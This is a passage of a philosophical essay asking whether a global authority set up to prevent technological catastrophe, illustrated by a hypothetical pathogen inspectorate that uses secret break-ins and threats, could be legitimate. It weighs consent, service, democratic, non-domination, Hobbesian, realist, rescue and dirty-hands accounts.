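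Simmons illustrates the difference with Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. If outsiders imposed such a state on a population by force, it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of the inhabitants would, even if it protected everybody. Dietrich's *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (2014) also argues from Locke that people's interest in having a state does not vindicate the use of governmental power.

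The inspectorate fails this test for two reasons. First, governments signed the treaty, but most of their citizens did not agree to anything. Citizens' approval in surveys is no substitute for consent, because people can think an authority is legitimate without consenting to it. Applbaum describes an English subject of James I who thinks the king is legitimate because she has learned that he answers to God alone. She dislikes how he rules and would refuse her consent if it counted, but she believes it does not. Second, anyone who did agree to the inspectorate agreed only to inspections and did not know about the threats.

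Suppose instead that every scientist who wants to work on pathogens must sign a licence allowing inspectors to enter her laboratory at night without warning. If she signs freely, the entry no longer wrongs her. On the consent account, an authority's standing and the permissibility of its conduct therefore tend to go together, because the same agreement gives the inspectors authority over her and permits them to enter. An authority with standing can still act impermissibly if a measure harms people who signed nothing, such as her children.

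Joseph Raz instead bases authority on the service it does for the people under it. Under his test, the normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to work out and follow those reasons himself. A directive that passes this test replaces some of his own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz does not generally require consent or votes.

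In *Political Legitimacy without a (Claim-) Right to Rule*, Reglitz (2015) gives the example of a father with a dangerous disease. The leading specialist in the disease gives priority to patients who are his friends. The father is right to object, but if the specialist will treat him well, he has strong reason to follow the specialist's instructions so that he can live to look after his child. The favouritism is wrong, but it does not cancel the specialist's authority over the treatment.

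The inspectorate could have authority of the same kind. Even a good scientist may misjudge how dangerous an altered strain is, and one mistake could cause a catastrophe. If the inspectorate's experts judged more reliably than she did, she would do better to accept their decisions than to rely on her own judgment, whoever had appointed them. Raz later restricted his thesis to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself, but handling a lethal pathogen is surely one of those.

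But the inspectorate has not published any decisions, and Raz's test does not cover what it does instead. A break-in is not a directive, so nobody can obey or disobey it. A threat does tell the scientist what to do. But if she destroys a culture because an agent has mentioned her son's school, she is not treating the agent's word as binding, since she would do the same for a gangster. On Raz's account, the inspectorate might have the authority to decide which strains to ban, but that would not give it the authority to blackmail anyone.

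Secrecy creates a further difficulty. Krehoff (2011), in *The Legitimacy of International Legal Institutions*, accepts the basis of Raz's account but adds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about what an authority is for and what it can do. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether obeying it would help them do their duty. Krehoff therefore makes openness to every subject a condition of legitimacy, while others value it mainly as a way of checking on an institution. On this view, keeping the date of an inspection secret would probably do no harm, but hiding the fact that the whole system runs on blackmail would, because scientists would then badly misunderstand the body they were supposed to trust.

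Democratic theorists give more weight to how people reach a decision. Thomas Christiano, whose view Reglitz sets out, starts from everyone's interest in having a say in decisions that deeply affect their lives. When people disagree about what to do, a vote in which each has an equal say settles the matter and publicly treats them as equals. On this view, a democratic assembly has a right to rule because its citizens have equal rights to a say, so someone who disobeys it treats the other citizens as inferiors.

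On this account, popular support in a survey is not enough, because a survey gives nobody a say. If an elected world assembly had created the inspectorate, people might owe obedience to its decisions, but they still could not have voted for or against methods they did not know about. The assembly could avoid this problem by openly passing a law that allowed secret searches under certain conditions.

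There is no such assembly, and Christiano does not think the conditions for one exist. People have very unequal stakes in international decisions, so an equal vote for everyone would not be fair. For example, some countries depend on trade far more than others. Christiano concludes that there is an impasse over problems such as global poverty. Solving them takes international institutions with authority, and these cannot be legitimate because they cannot be democratic.

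Reglitz thinks the impasse comes from a mistaken idea of what a right to rule is. Many philosophers treat it as a claim to be obeyed, and many also think that rights exist to protect some interest of the people who hold them. On these assumptions, the only interest the right to rule could plausibly protect is each citizen's interest in having a say, because a king's or minister's interest in holding office doesn't have the required kind of moral weight. Only democracies could then have a full right to rule. Reglitz finds this hard to believe, because it implies that before the first democracy no government had ever given its subjects a binding reason to obey, even when it forbade murder and theft. They might have had a duty not to kill, but the government's command would have added nothing to it.

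He proposes that a right to rule is basically a power to command that rests on the interests of the people under it, as in Raz's account. Global bodies without a democratic mandate could then legitimately enforce fairly uncontroversial duties, such as a ban on aggressive war. Following Allen Buchanan, he adds that an authority needs democratic authorisation where this is possible without too much risk to basic rights.

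The argument from impasse is not strong by itself, because a theory may be right to imply that nobody has the authority to solve an urgent problem. Reglitz's point about the time before democracy is better, though he recognises that some readers will accept that no earlier government was legitimate. One could also reply to Christiano that unequal stakes matter less here than in trade, because almost everyone has a similar stake in stopping a pathogen that could kill billions. The burden of inspection, however, would fall mostly on the countries with the most laboratories.

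Even if Reglitz is right, he has shown only that a global authority can do without a vote. It would still need some kind of permission for what it does to people. Christiano's own compromise explicitly requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, an international institution is legitimate to the extent that highly representative states have consented to it after fair negotiation, provided that it does not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. States need not respect a refusal that is unreasonable or irrational. The inspectorate's treaty might pass this test, depending on who signed it and how they negotiated, but a standing practice of threatening people's families would fail because it would systematically undermine basic rights.

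Accounts based on freedom from domination leave much less room than the earlier accounts for an authority with good standing but bad conduct. Smith argues that how an authority coerces, including its procedures and means, matters as much as its goals. He builds on Philip Pettit's idea that people are dominated when they are subject to someone's arbitrary superior power, even if that person never uses it.

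Smith imagines a community whose members work in the fields and must return each evening to a fortified building. A man in an impenetrable office uses a button to control the only door. In one version, he always lets everyone through. In another, he makes them dance first. In a third, he makes them exercise, which improves their health. Smith counts all three as domination because the man can treat the residents however he likes. In a fourth version, the residents can vote to replace him, which makes them much freer because he has to answer to them.

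The inspectorate is like the man in the office. Even if its agents stopped threatening people and broke into a laboratory only when they had excellent evidence, the scientists would still depend on the agents' good will, because they could not appeal to a court or have anybody dismissed. On this account, the inspectorate would have standing only if it were subject to outside checks that it could not escape, however well its agents behaved.

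Preventing a plague might justify some domination by the inspectorate, since Smith calls domination a pro tanto wrong, which something else may outweigh. But he also treats adequate protection from domination as a necessary part of rightful authority, so showing that the inspectorate was justified would not show that it was legitimate. This standard is demanding. Smith considers several proposals for reforming world politics, from a league of free states to a world state, and finds that each would either leave domination in place or be impossible to reach without damaging the just relations that citizens of legitimate states already have.

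### A right that nobody may use

Suppose one of these accounts is correct and the inspectorate meets that account's condition, but everything it does in the case at hand is wrong. How much of its right to rule remains depends on whether such a right is a liberty, a claim to obedience or a power to change people's duties.

If an authority's right is only a liberty, meaning a permission to make people comply, then it is incoherent to say that the authority has this right but no permissible way to use it. Someone who may not take any route to Paris may not go to Paris. Similarly, an inspectorate that may not use any available method of enforcement does not have permission to enforce.

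A claim, by contrast, can survive even if its holder has no decent way of enforcing it. A lender is still owed her money even when the only way to collect it is to break the borrower's fingers. If scientists owed the inspectorate obedience, they would still owe it however badly its agents behaved, unless that behaviour cancelled the obligation. On Locke's view it eventually would, because the agents would have exceeded the terms of the consent.

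Someone can also have a power without being permitted to use it. If a woman sells her house after promising her brother she never would, she wrongs him, but the buyer still becomes the owner. An authority could likewise do wrong by issuing an order and still change what people are required to do.

Applbaum thinks legitimacy is a moral power of this sort. A legitimate authority can create and enforce institutional duties, such as legal ones. Its subjects need not have a moral duty to obey, but they have a liability, meaning they are open to morally justified enforcement. He wants to leave room for civil disobedience, where someone is right to break an unjust law made by a legitimate government.

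He also uses NATO's intervention in Kosovo to argue that legitimacy does not always create a moral duty to obey. He argues that three claims cannot all be true: that NATO was morally permitted to intervene, that the international law forbidding it was legitimate, and that legitimacy always creates such a duty. He is surest of the first, and giving up the third lets him leave open whether the law was legitimate.

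On this account, an authority can be wrong quite often and keep its right to rule. A subject can complain that a law is stupid or unfair, but not that it is an unauthorised abuse of power, because the authority had the right to make the decision even if it decided wrongly. If the inspectorate's only fault were that it banned too many harmless strains, it would keep its right to rule, even if every ban so far had been a mistake.

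Blackmail is not a mistake of that kind, because nobody can be open to *justified* enforcement by threats against her children. If such threats were the only way anyone could ever enforce the inspectorate's decisions, there would be no liability and therefore no power, and the right would be incoherent on Applbaum's account too.

Usually, though, someone else could do the enforcing. National police could search the laboratories with a warrant, and national courts could try the scientists. International bodies often already work this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, when the World Trade Organization finds that one state has broken the trade rules, it permits the injured state to retaliate instead of punishing the offender directly. Copp thinks of legitimacy as a bundle of rights, so on his view the inspectorate could have the right to decide which strains to ban but lack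 the right to send its own agents to enforce the ban.

As things stand, that right would be empty, because the inspectorate never decides anything. It is like a man who has a valid licence to fish in one lake but only poaches in another, so that his licence covers none of the fishing he does.

Much also depends on whether the inspectorate lacks better means or merely does not use them. If open inspections would work just as well, it could switch to them and begin to exercise its right properly at once. The accounts disagree about how long it would keep that right while it continued to use illegitimate means. On Raz's test, it would keep the right for as long as scientists would do better by following its decisions. Applbaum denies that a government can be legitimate if it violates fundamental human rights, though he says he still has to argue for this.

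If open inspections would not work, perhaps because a laboratory can hide a vial in a few minutes, the inspectorate cannot do its job by any means it has a right to use. The people who approved its mandate wanted the pathogen stopped, but their approval of that aim does not permit the agents to do whatever would achieve it.

A scientist could therefore have some duties to the inspectorate but not others. If it did publish a decision banning a doubtful strain, she might have a duty to comply, even if she thought the decision mistaken. But she would have no duty to let its agents in at night, and could change the locks to keep them out.

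## Does preventing catastrophe make an authority legitimate?

The inspectorate's director might tell the scientist who changes her locks that she is alive only because his agents have stopped everyone else's laboratories from releasing a plague. Raz would give the inspectorate authority where its expert decisions help her act on reasons she already has. The director makes the simpler claim that keeping billions of people alive earns the inspectorate the right to give them orders.

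The best-known version of this view comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that subjects must obey their sovereign for as long as he can protect them, and no longer.

### Protection and obedience

Hobbes begins with people whom nobody rules. Each has what he calls the right of nature, a liberty to use his own power in whatever way he judges will keep him alive. Almost anything might help a person against an enemy, so in practice he has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. Hobbes argues that nobody can be secure while everyone keeps this right. The argument does not depend on people being wicked, because a peaceable man who fears his neighbour may decide that striking first is his best hope, and the neighbour can reason the same way about him.

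It would be foolish for one person to give up this right alone. Hobbes's solution is a covenant in which each person tells every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to a certain man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. Hobbes holds that, in the same words, they authorise everything the new sovereign does. The subjects make this covenant with one another, so the sovereign is not a party to it and promises nothing.

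Hobbes argues that subjects cannot give up the right to defend themselves when nobody else can, so their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them. "The end of Obedience is Protection", he writes, where "end" means purpose. A man gives his obedience wherever he finds protection, whether in his own sword or in somebody else's.

Hobbes argued for a sovereign in each country, not one over the whole world. He saw that kings face one another much as people do without a government, with weapons pointed and spies in each other's countries. But he thought this less miserable than a war of individuals, because subjects could still get on with their work behind their own country's frontier. In a vulnerable world, no state could protect its people on its own if anyone abroad could release a pathogen that kills billions. Hobbes's reason for having a sovereign in each country would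 then become a reason for having one over all of them.

So the director has a serious argument, but he faces two difficulties that an ordinary sovereign mostly does not.

One difficulty is that people can't see the protection. A shopkeeper can tell whether the king's officers keep robbers off the road, but the inspectorate prevents an event that has never happened. Suppose the chance of a man-made plague would be 1 per cent a year without the inspectorate. There would then be an 82 per cent chance of going twenty years without a plague by luck alone, so the director's clean record over that time would tell us very little about whether his agents do any good. If the yearly risk were 10 per cent, that chance would be only about 12 per cent, and the same record would be much stronger evidence. But people would disagree about the size of the risk, and therefore about how much the record shows.

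The other difficulty is that the scientist needs protection from the inspectorate, whose agents have threatened her son. The inspectorate makes her safer from the plague but much less safe from armed strangers. Under Hobbes's principles, she may resist if the agents come to kill her, but she has no one to complain to and no standing to say that they have governed her badly.

### What a state owes each of its subjects

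The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams accepted Hobbes's starting point but rejected his conclusion. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) calls securing "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation" the first political question, because people must solve it before they can solve, or even raise, any other. They must also keep solving it, since order can always break down again.

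A state that fails to keep the peace is not legitimate. Hobbes thought, very roughly, that keeping the peace is enough to make a state legitimate. Williams explains that Hobbes could think this because he believed the conditions for peace, at least in his own time, were so demanding that they left little choice about how to arrange anything else. But if several arrangements would keep the peace, it is reasonable to ask why people should live under one rather than another.

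That matters for a stabilising authority. If only one scheme could prevent the catastrophe, the director could defend using his agents by saying that the alternative is mass death. But if open inspections with a right of appeal would do nearly as well, he has to explain why his inspections are closed and allow no appeal.

Williams thinks a ruler owes a justification for his power to every person he governs. Suppose one man forces another to do something, says it would be wrong to fight back, and calls on bystanders to condemn any resistance. He is claiming to be more than just the stronger of the two, and since might is not in itself right, he owes a justification beyond his strength. Williams calls this requirement the *basic legitimation demand* when it applies to a state. He insists that it comes from within politics rather than from an outside morality. Politics is supposed to replace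 the situation in which one group terrorises another, so a state that terrorises some of its people has become part of the problem it was meant to solve.

Williams's example of power without any claim to legitimacy is ancient Sparta. The Spartans held a subject people, the Helots, in something like slavery, and in at least one period Spartan officials declared war on them each time they took office. The Spartans did not pretend that the Helots ought to obey. They treated them as enemies, and saw a Helot revolt as an enemy fighting back. Williams thinks this treatment surely violated the Helots' rights, but it was not a failed attempt at legitimate government, because the Spartans were not trying to govern the Helots legitimately.

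Like Sparta, Bostrom's superpower could rely on force without claiming a right to use it. It could hold a stabilising capacity and threaten to bomb any laboratory it dislikes, without claiming that anyone does wrong by hiding one. It would then be at war with everyone it watches. A stabilising *authority* has given up that option because it claims a right, which it must then justify.

The inspectorate could tell the scientist that a plague would kill her along with everyone else, and that nobody can prevent one without looking inside laboratories. That would justify a good deal of inspection to her as well as to her neighbours, but not the threats to her family. Williams pays particular attention to people whom a state leaves badly exposed to the things anyone has reason to fear, such as pain, humiliation and death. If a group has virtually no protection from officials, he says, there is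 nothing to say to its members to explain why they shouldn't revolt. Pathogen researchers under the inspectorate are close to that position.

### Acceptance that fear produces

The director may cite surveys showing that most people accept his explanation. Williams also has a test for this, the *critical theory principle*, which says that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

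Williams disagrees here with Hobbes, who thought that people who submit to a conqueror for fear of their lives are bound by their submission. On Williams's principle, their submission shows only that they fear the conqueror, so it is not evidence that his rule is legitimate.

The principle is easy to apply to a crude tyranny. If everyone wore Bostrom's freedom tag, and officers questioned anyone whom the tag recorded complaining about it, a poll showing 95 per cent approval would be worthless. Some people might lie to the pollster. Others would approve sincerely, but their approval would not count, because they would have stopped complaining, then stopped hearing complaints, and come to think there were none.

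Most cases are less clear, and Williams admits it is hard to decide what "produced by" covers. Every state runs or regulates schools, and children leave them broadly in favour of the state. If that were enough to invalidate their acceptance, no government could meet the demand.

Preventing catastrophe is a harder case than schooling because the inspectorate has good reason to keep some facts secret. A full account of how a strain could kill billions would help somebody who wanted to make it. People would therefore have to rely largely on the inspectorate's word about the danger that justifies its powers. If it may also punish anyone who publishes doubts, on the ground that they reveal too much, then people's belief in that danger depends on the power it is supposed to justify. Williams says that liberals value free speech in the first instance because citizens need to know whether their state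 is meeting the basic legitimation demand. An authority could partly make up for the secrecy by showing the evidence to scientists whom it neither appoints nor pays, and letting them say publicly whether they found it convincing. This would not work if the authority ruled by fear as well as surveillance, since the scientists would be afraid too.

Williams accepts that some non-liberal states have been legitimate. He thinks what counts as a justification depends on what makes sense to people in their circumstances, and kings have governed with justifications that made sense to their subjects, though we no longer believe them. In the modern world, he thinks, only some form of liberal state meets the demand, because the older stories about birth and hierarchy no longer convince people. He also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. The dependence on circumstances is awkward for a world authority,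 which would have to satisfy about eight billion people at once, not all of whom find a vote the obvious source of authority.

Even perfect benevolence would not settle whom an authority answers to. In a lecture on humanitarian intervention, which Geoffrey Hawthorn describes in his introduction to the book, Williams imagined an ideal rescue force funded by limitlessly generous billionaires, run by independent people of good judgement, and strong enough to face down any state. If the force answered to governments, it would meet the usual political obstacles. Someone might suggest that a force able to ignore governments would answer to the moral consciousness of humankind, but Hawthorn treats that as no answer. An ideal stabilising authority would be more heavily armed than the rescue force and would face the same problem.

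### Living and living well

The political theorist Ross Mittiga has made the most direct recent case for safety, in a 2022 article in the *American Political Science Review* that he developed into a 2024 book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*. He writes about climate change, but his reasoning applies more generally. Matthias Brinkmann (2025) sets out the main steps of the argument in a review of the book.

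Mittiga distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. A government has *foundational legitimacy* if it meets its citizens' essential safety needs and is able and willing to keep doing so. No government can be legitimate without it. A government has *contingent legitimacy* if it uses its power in ways that are in principle acceptable to everyone subject to it. Mittiga takes this idea from Williams, and both think that what it requires changes with time and place. In today's liberal states, the requirements include democracy and individual rights.

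A government can usually satisfy the demands of both foundational and contingent legitimacy. When it cannot, Mittiga gives priority to safety. He argues that foundational legitimacy concerns survival while contingent legitimacy concerns living well, and that people must survive in order to live well. He appeals to what people already accept in wars and pandemics. In 2020 many elected governments ordered people to stay at home and forbade them to visit their dying parents. Such orders would have been outrageous in normal times. Many people objected to particular rules, but few concluded that a government had lost its right to rule by issuing them.

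It follows that a government that fails to reduce the threat of catastrophe becomes illegitimate, however democratic it is, and that authoritarian institutions become legitimate if they are the only way to avert the threat. Mittiga takes no position on whether they ever are the only way. As Brinkmann stresses, Mittiga offers the second result as a warning. If a bad enough emergency could make authoritarian power legitimate, then people who dread that outcome should act early, while milder measures would still be enough.

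Mittiga takes acting early to mean cutting emissions so that nobody needs emergency powers, but for Bostrom it may mean building the surveillance system in advance, which is close to what Mittiga wants to avoid.

The pandemic analogy supports less than it seems to. The governments that closed schools in 2020 mostly had a mandate from an earlier election and faced another one later. They relied on legitimacy they already had, which the inspectorate lacks. A private company that had locked people in their homes that month, for the same good reason, would not have become their government by doing so.

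### How bad, and how likely?

Mittiga's priority rule is most convincing when the alternative is the end of political life. In the book he defines political catastrophe as the loss of the conditions that make justice and political stability possible. Its main feature is scarcity so extreme that people can meet their basic needs only by stopping others from meeting theirs. Brinkmann accepts that ordinary morality may no longer apply in such a world, and that the threat of such a world could permit a great deal. He doubts that the argument extends to anything milder. A patient who will die horribly unless he changes how he lives should obviously change, but one who faces only a serious loss in his quality of life may reasonably decide that some risks are worth taking.

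Devastation in Bostrom's sense falls on the milder side of this line, at least at its lower end. The death of 15 per cent of humanity would not obviously destroy the conditions for justice. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and kings, courts and town councils went on working. Someone who wants to suspend democracy to prevent such devastation therefore can't just argue that there would otherwise be no democracy left to protect. She has to argue that the lives saved outweigh the liberties lost. They may well do so, but this is a different argument from Mittiga's.

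The same problem arises with probability. Nobody can live well without being alive, but people still drive to the seaside, accepting a small risk of death for a good afternoon. Even if being alive has priority over living well, it does not follow that every reduction in the risk of death does too.

Brinkmann makes a related point, which I think is the strongest objection to the distinction itself. Every society has some crime, unrest and other dangers, and citizens have to decide how much of this they will tolerate. That seems to be a question of what is acceptable, which belongs to contingent legitimacy. So a government cannot establish as a plain fact that its people are unsafe before asking what they would accept.

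In the invented figures given earlier for the two stabilising capacities, legitimate means would cut the risk of devastation to 3 per cent and unrestricted means would cut it to 0.5 per cent. If a 3 per cent risk leaves "essential safety needs" unmet, foundational legitimacy calls for the unrestricted capacity; otherwise the limited one is enough. Measurement cannot settle whether a 3 per cent risk is tolerable, and an authority that decided this for itself would be no more constrained than a superpower that judges its own emergencies.

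Brinkmann also raises the case of Bangladesh, which did little to cause climate change but is acutely threatened by it. Its government may want to protect its people but lack the power to do so. Mittiga's formula would then seem to make the government illegitimate, which is surprising given that Bangladesh is the victim.

In a vulnerable world, every country would be in Bangladesh's position. No government could protect its citizens from a pathogen that a stranger might release on another continent, so none would have foundational legitimacy until some global body controlled the danger. This probably means that the formula is too demanding. A government that does what it can, and works with others on the rest, does not lose its right to rule because physics or biology happens to make mass destruction easy. A defender of world authority might instead welcome the result, since it would leave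 the stabilising authority as the only legitimate government on earth. Brinkmann remarks that Mittiga leaves unclear what his approach implies for international institutions, a gap that matters most in a vulnerable world.

### When people do not see the danger

Both Williams and Mittiga belong to, or borrow from, a school called political realism, which tries to understand politics without deriving it from moral theory. Dominik Austrup, in *Realism, Legitimacy, and Climate Change*, argues that two realist commitments conflict in the case of climate change. Realists judge a regime's legitimacy by what its people actually believe about it. They also hold, following Max Weber, that leaders should above all avoid disastrous outcomes for their people. But citizens often do not support the measures needed to avoid disaster. Austrup thinks realists can and should then put avoiding it first.

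The conflict would be worse in a vulnerable world, because an authority could be right about the danger and unable to show it. Anyone can look up temperature records, but there is no comparable record for a devastating technology that hasn't been invented yet, and some of the evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

Austrup's priority is easy to accept if we stipulate that the disaster is coming, but a leader can never be certain of that. He has to rely on advisers who may be wrong and on his own belief that he is the responsible one. Many more rulers have been sure that only they could save their people from ruin than have been right about it. A leader might still be justified in acting against public opinion, as a captain might be in locking a drunken crew out of the wheelhouse. But because the public can't tell him from a leader who is merely deluded, we have reason to doubt that acting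 this way gives him a *right to rule* that they must recognise.

### Would authoritarian rule deliver the safety?

If the right to rule comes from protection, an authority that does not protect has no claim to rule. *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, 2025) attacks Mittiga's argument on this point. Authoritarian rulers silence critics and so cut themselves off from bad news. Lazar and Wallace report that officials in China have switched off air-pollution monitors when the readings rose, put them in clean areas, or invented the data. The leader then believes that things are fine. Even if the right person could take charge, others with different ideas of what humanity needs would try to replace him, with everything at stake.

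Lazar and Wallace acknowledge that democracies do not always listen. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, they write, officials sidelined local expertise when they fought wildfires. The Tsilhqot'in Nation, which had managed fire on the same land for generations, pressed the province to account for this. That pressure helped bring about a new system of shared emergency powers, which Lazar and Wallace concede is untested.

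In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies that his critics misread him. He supports democracy and thinks authoritarian rule could be legitimate only "perhaps in the most dire circumstances", and then under strict limits. He denies having claimed that authoritarian states do better on climate. He says that there is little strong research on the question, that what exists shows no clear advantage for either kind of regime, and that almost every government has failed. He prefers citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot and real legal power, though he expects some people to call them authoritarian when they restrict property and privilege.

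The two sides disagree about how well democracies perform, but neither offers evidence that authoritarian governments do better. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues 2025) also rejects authoritarianism, and does not treat regime type as the main constraint on climate policy. Mittiga's conditional can still be true, but present evidence on climate change gives no reason to think its condition is met.

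How far this applies to a stabilising authority depends on the danger. A reply to Mittiga published by ZNetwork argues that climate policy needs popular consent because nearly everything people do affects the climate. It contrasts this with the hole in the ozone layer, which governments and experts handled comparatively well without much public involvement. Worse global warming, Bostrom's Type-2b example, is plainly the first kind of problem. A pathogen that only a few hundred laboratories could make is more like the ozone hole. "Easy nukes" is somewhere in between, because the police could act without public enthusiasm but would need people to report neighbours who had the materials.

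Lazar and Wallace argue that no single state could call authoritarian climate measures necessary unless all the key states adopted them too, since one country's cuts would not solve the problem. This objection is weaker against a world authority, because its measures would not be limited to one country.

Mittiga's position also contains a tension. He writes that no environmental policy, "however effective or direly needed", could legitimate a regime that enslaves women. He is surely right, but if safety always came first, a dire enough need should legitimate even that regime. He must think there is a minimum of decent treatment that no need can override, and the distinction between living and living well does not explain where that minimum comes from. Williams's account explains it better. A woman enslaved by the state lives in the conditions the state was supposed to end, so for her it has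 not solved the first political question. The same is true of the scientist whose son the agents have threatened.

### Coercing some people to rescue others

Hobbes argues that each subject herself benefits from having a sovereign. This argument has little force for someone who would rather risk living without a sovereign. In the 1990s, the American philosopher Christopher Wellman proposed a different argument that starts from the duty to rescue.

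Suppose a child is having a severe allergic reaction, and the owner of the only car nearby refuses to lend it. A passer-by takes the car and drives the child to hospital. Normally that would be theft, but here it seems permissible, because the child is in grave danger, there is no other way to save her, and the owner loses only the use of his car for an hour. It doesn't matter whether he benefits or whether he agreed.

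Wellman thinks that states may coerce people on the same ground. Without a state, everyone would live in serious danger from everyone else. A state can remove the danger only by making everyone in its territory obey common rules, and the burden on each person is reasonable. So the state may coerce even someone who would rather take her chances without a state, for the sake of her neighbours. Wellman treats whether she also has a duty to obey as a separate question.

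The argument applies across borders. If a laboratory in Oslo endangers a child in Lima, the child needs rescue as much as if she lived next door to the laboratory. The argument seems to fit Bostrom's delinquent state especially well, because that state refuses to monitor its people on the grounds that its constitution protects privacy. Its citizens may value their privacy more than their safety, but they cannot make that choice for the child in Lima.

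However, the rescue has to be necessary, which limits what a world authority could claim. If Norway inspects its own laboratories properly, nobody needs to send foreign agents there. Wellman's argument would then support a body that steps in only where a state cannot or will not do the work, which is much less than a world government. The argument also does not establish who may step in. If China and the United States are both ready to carry out the rescue, both meet the conditions, and the argument gives neither a right to exclude the other.

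The burden must also be reasonable, and lifelong surveillance is a much heavier burden than losing the use of a car for an hour. In the "easy nukes" case, suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city of a million people. Exempting one randomly chosen person from wearing the tag would then cause roughly one expected death, since that person has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Most people would say that a person may have to bear quite a heavy burden to prevent one death. But the result depends entirely on the figures, and above all on whether the technology exists. The table assumes that the tag always works and that every attack kills a million people.

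| People who would attack | Chance that the technology appears in a lifetime | Expected deaths prevented by watching one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Certain | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

In the bottom row, the authority would watch 100,000 people from birth to death to save one life. That is hard to describe as a rescue that places a reasonable burden on each of them. Milder measures are much easier to justify. A customer check at a company that sells DNA barely burdens the customer, so even a small chance of preventing a plague could make it reasonable.

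A merely possible danger may not be enough to permit a rescue. Mittiga imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid that is highly likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century. He argues against Lazar and Wallace that this would be an emergency even though it is neither sudden nor brief. That seems right, and Wellman's argument could cover it, because the asteroid is already on its way and people are already in danger. But nobody has seen a black ball, a technology that would bring catastrophe, and there may be none in the urn, in which case nobody needs to be rescued from one.

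Uncertainty alone does not rule out coercion, since a town may close a bridge that has a small chance of collapsing. But the town's engineers have inspected the bridge and can reopen it once they have repaired it. People who worry about black balls in general have no such inspection to cite and could never declare the urn safe. The man in the example gets his car back when the child reaches the hospital, but people under a standing system of surveillance against whatever someone may invent next would never get their privacy back.

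## When does an emergency permit means that are normally wrong?

Even an official who has no right to rule may sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. So the inspectorate's director could drop his claim to authority and defend only a particular act. Suppose a scientist has hidden a vial that could kill billions and will reveal its location only if his agents threaten her son. The director might grant that nobody owes him obedience and that the threat is a grave wrong, but say he has to make it anyway.

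A moral absolutist would forbid the threat whatever the consequences. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much welfare they produce, would tell the director to make the threat and feel no guilt about it. Many philosophers reject both answers but disagree about how much must be at stake before he may act, and about whether he still wrongs the boy if he does.

### Dirty hands

*Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate and finds it under terrorist attack. His officers have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, timed to explode within twenty-four hours. Although the politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily while running for office, he orders his officers to torture the man.

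Walzer thinks the politician may have done the right thing and is still guilty of a moral crime. He calls this having dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Nick and de Wijze remark that anyone who has written on the problem in the past fifty years has had to engage with his account.

A utilitarian can explain why the politician feels guilty without agreeing that he did wrong. On this account, moral rules summarize what has worked in the past, and a good person feels bad about breaking one even when breaking it is right. The feeling is useful because it stops people from breaking rules too readily. Walzer replies that someone who believes he is innocent, and that his guilt is merely useful, has no reason to go on feeling guilty. In Walzer's view, a rule still stands when we override it, and we know we have broken it.

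Walzer gives the example of a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he has killed anyone. A soldier who thinks the execution is right may feel better for not knowing, and there is no harm in that. But suppose a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort him, he cannot have taken the prisoner's innocence very seriously. A large system of preventive policing would offer its staff the same comfort by dividing the work among software that raises the alarm, an analyst who confirms it, and a guard who locks the door. On Walzer's view, staff who know that some of the people they lock up are innocent should not take that comfort.

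The obvious objection to the idea of dirty hands is that an act cannot be both right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Kai Nielsen dismisses the idea as a confusion. He thinks an agent faced with two evils should choose the lesser, and that feeling guilty about it is not the same as being guilty. Defenders have replied that morality makes conflicting demands in such cases, or that some necessity outside morality overrides morality.

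A more modest version of Walzer's claim avoids the contradiction. He notes Robert Nozick's 1968 suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations. On this view, the director could be right to threaten the boy and still owe him an explanation, an apology and years of help with his nightmares.

Walzer thinks an official with dirty hands should face a definite penalty, beyond any reparations. He compares the case with civil disobedience, in which a protester breaks the law for moral reasons and the state punishes him. When an official breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, usually nobody punishes him. If he merely suffers in private, he decides for himself how much he should suffer, and the rest of us cannot tell whether he does. A stabilising authority would make this problem worse, since no other body would be strong enough to punish its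 officials against its will.

Punishment is also hard to defend in principle. The Encyclopedia objects that it seems unjust to blame someone for doing what he had to do, and hypocritical if those who blame him wanted him to do it. It also reports Stephen de Wijze's proposal that all the citizens of a democracy help compensate the victims, perhaps through higher taxes. That would suit a world authority better than a trial would, because everyone the authority protects would share the cost.

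### Supreme emergency

Walzer's 1973 paper also includes a smaller case, in which a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local party boss. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where the stakes are far higher, he argued that a political community may deliberately kill innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. In a later essay, he described this as a case of dirty hands and said that only the prospect of a community's death would be enough.

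His example is the British bombing of German cities. In his view, a Nazi victory was so likely at first, and would have been so terrible, that Britain could justify bombing civilians, although it was gravely immoral. That period ended around the close of 1941, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After that, Britain no longer faced defeat, and the bombing was no longer justified. But Britain bombed most heavily after the emergency was over, using the means it had built up during it. The attacks that destroyed much of Hamburg and Dresden came in 1943 and 1945, when the bomber force was far larger.

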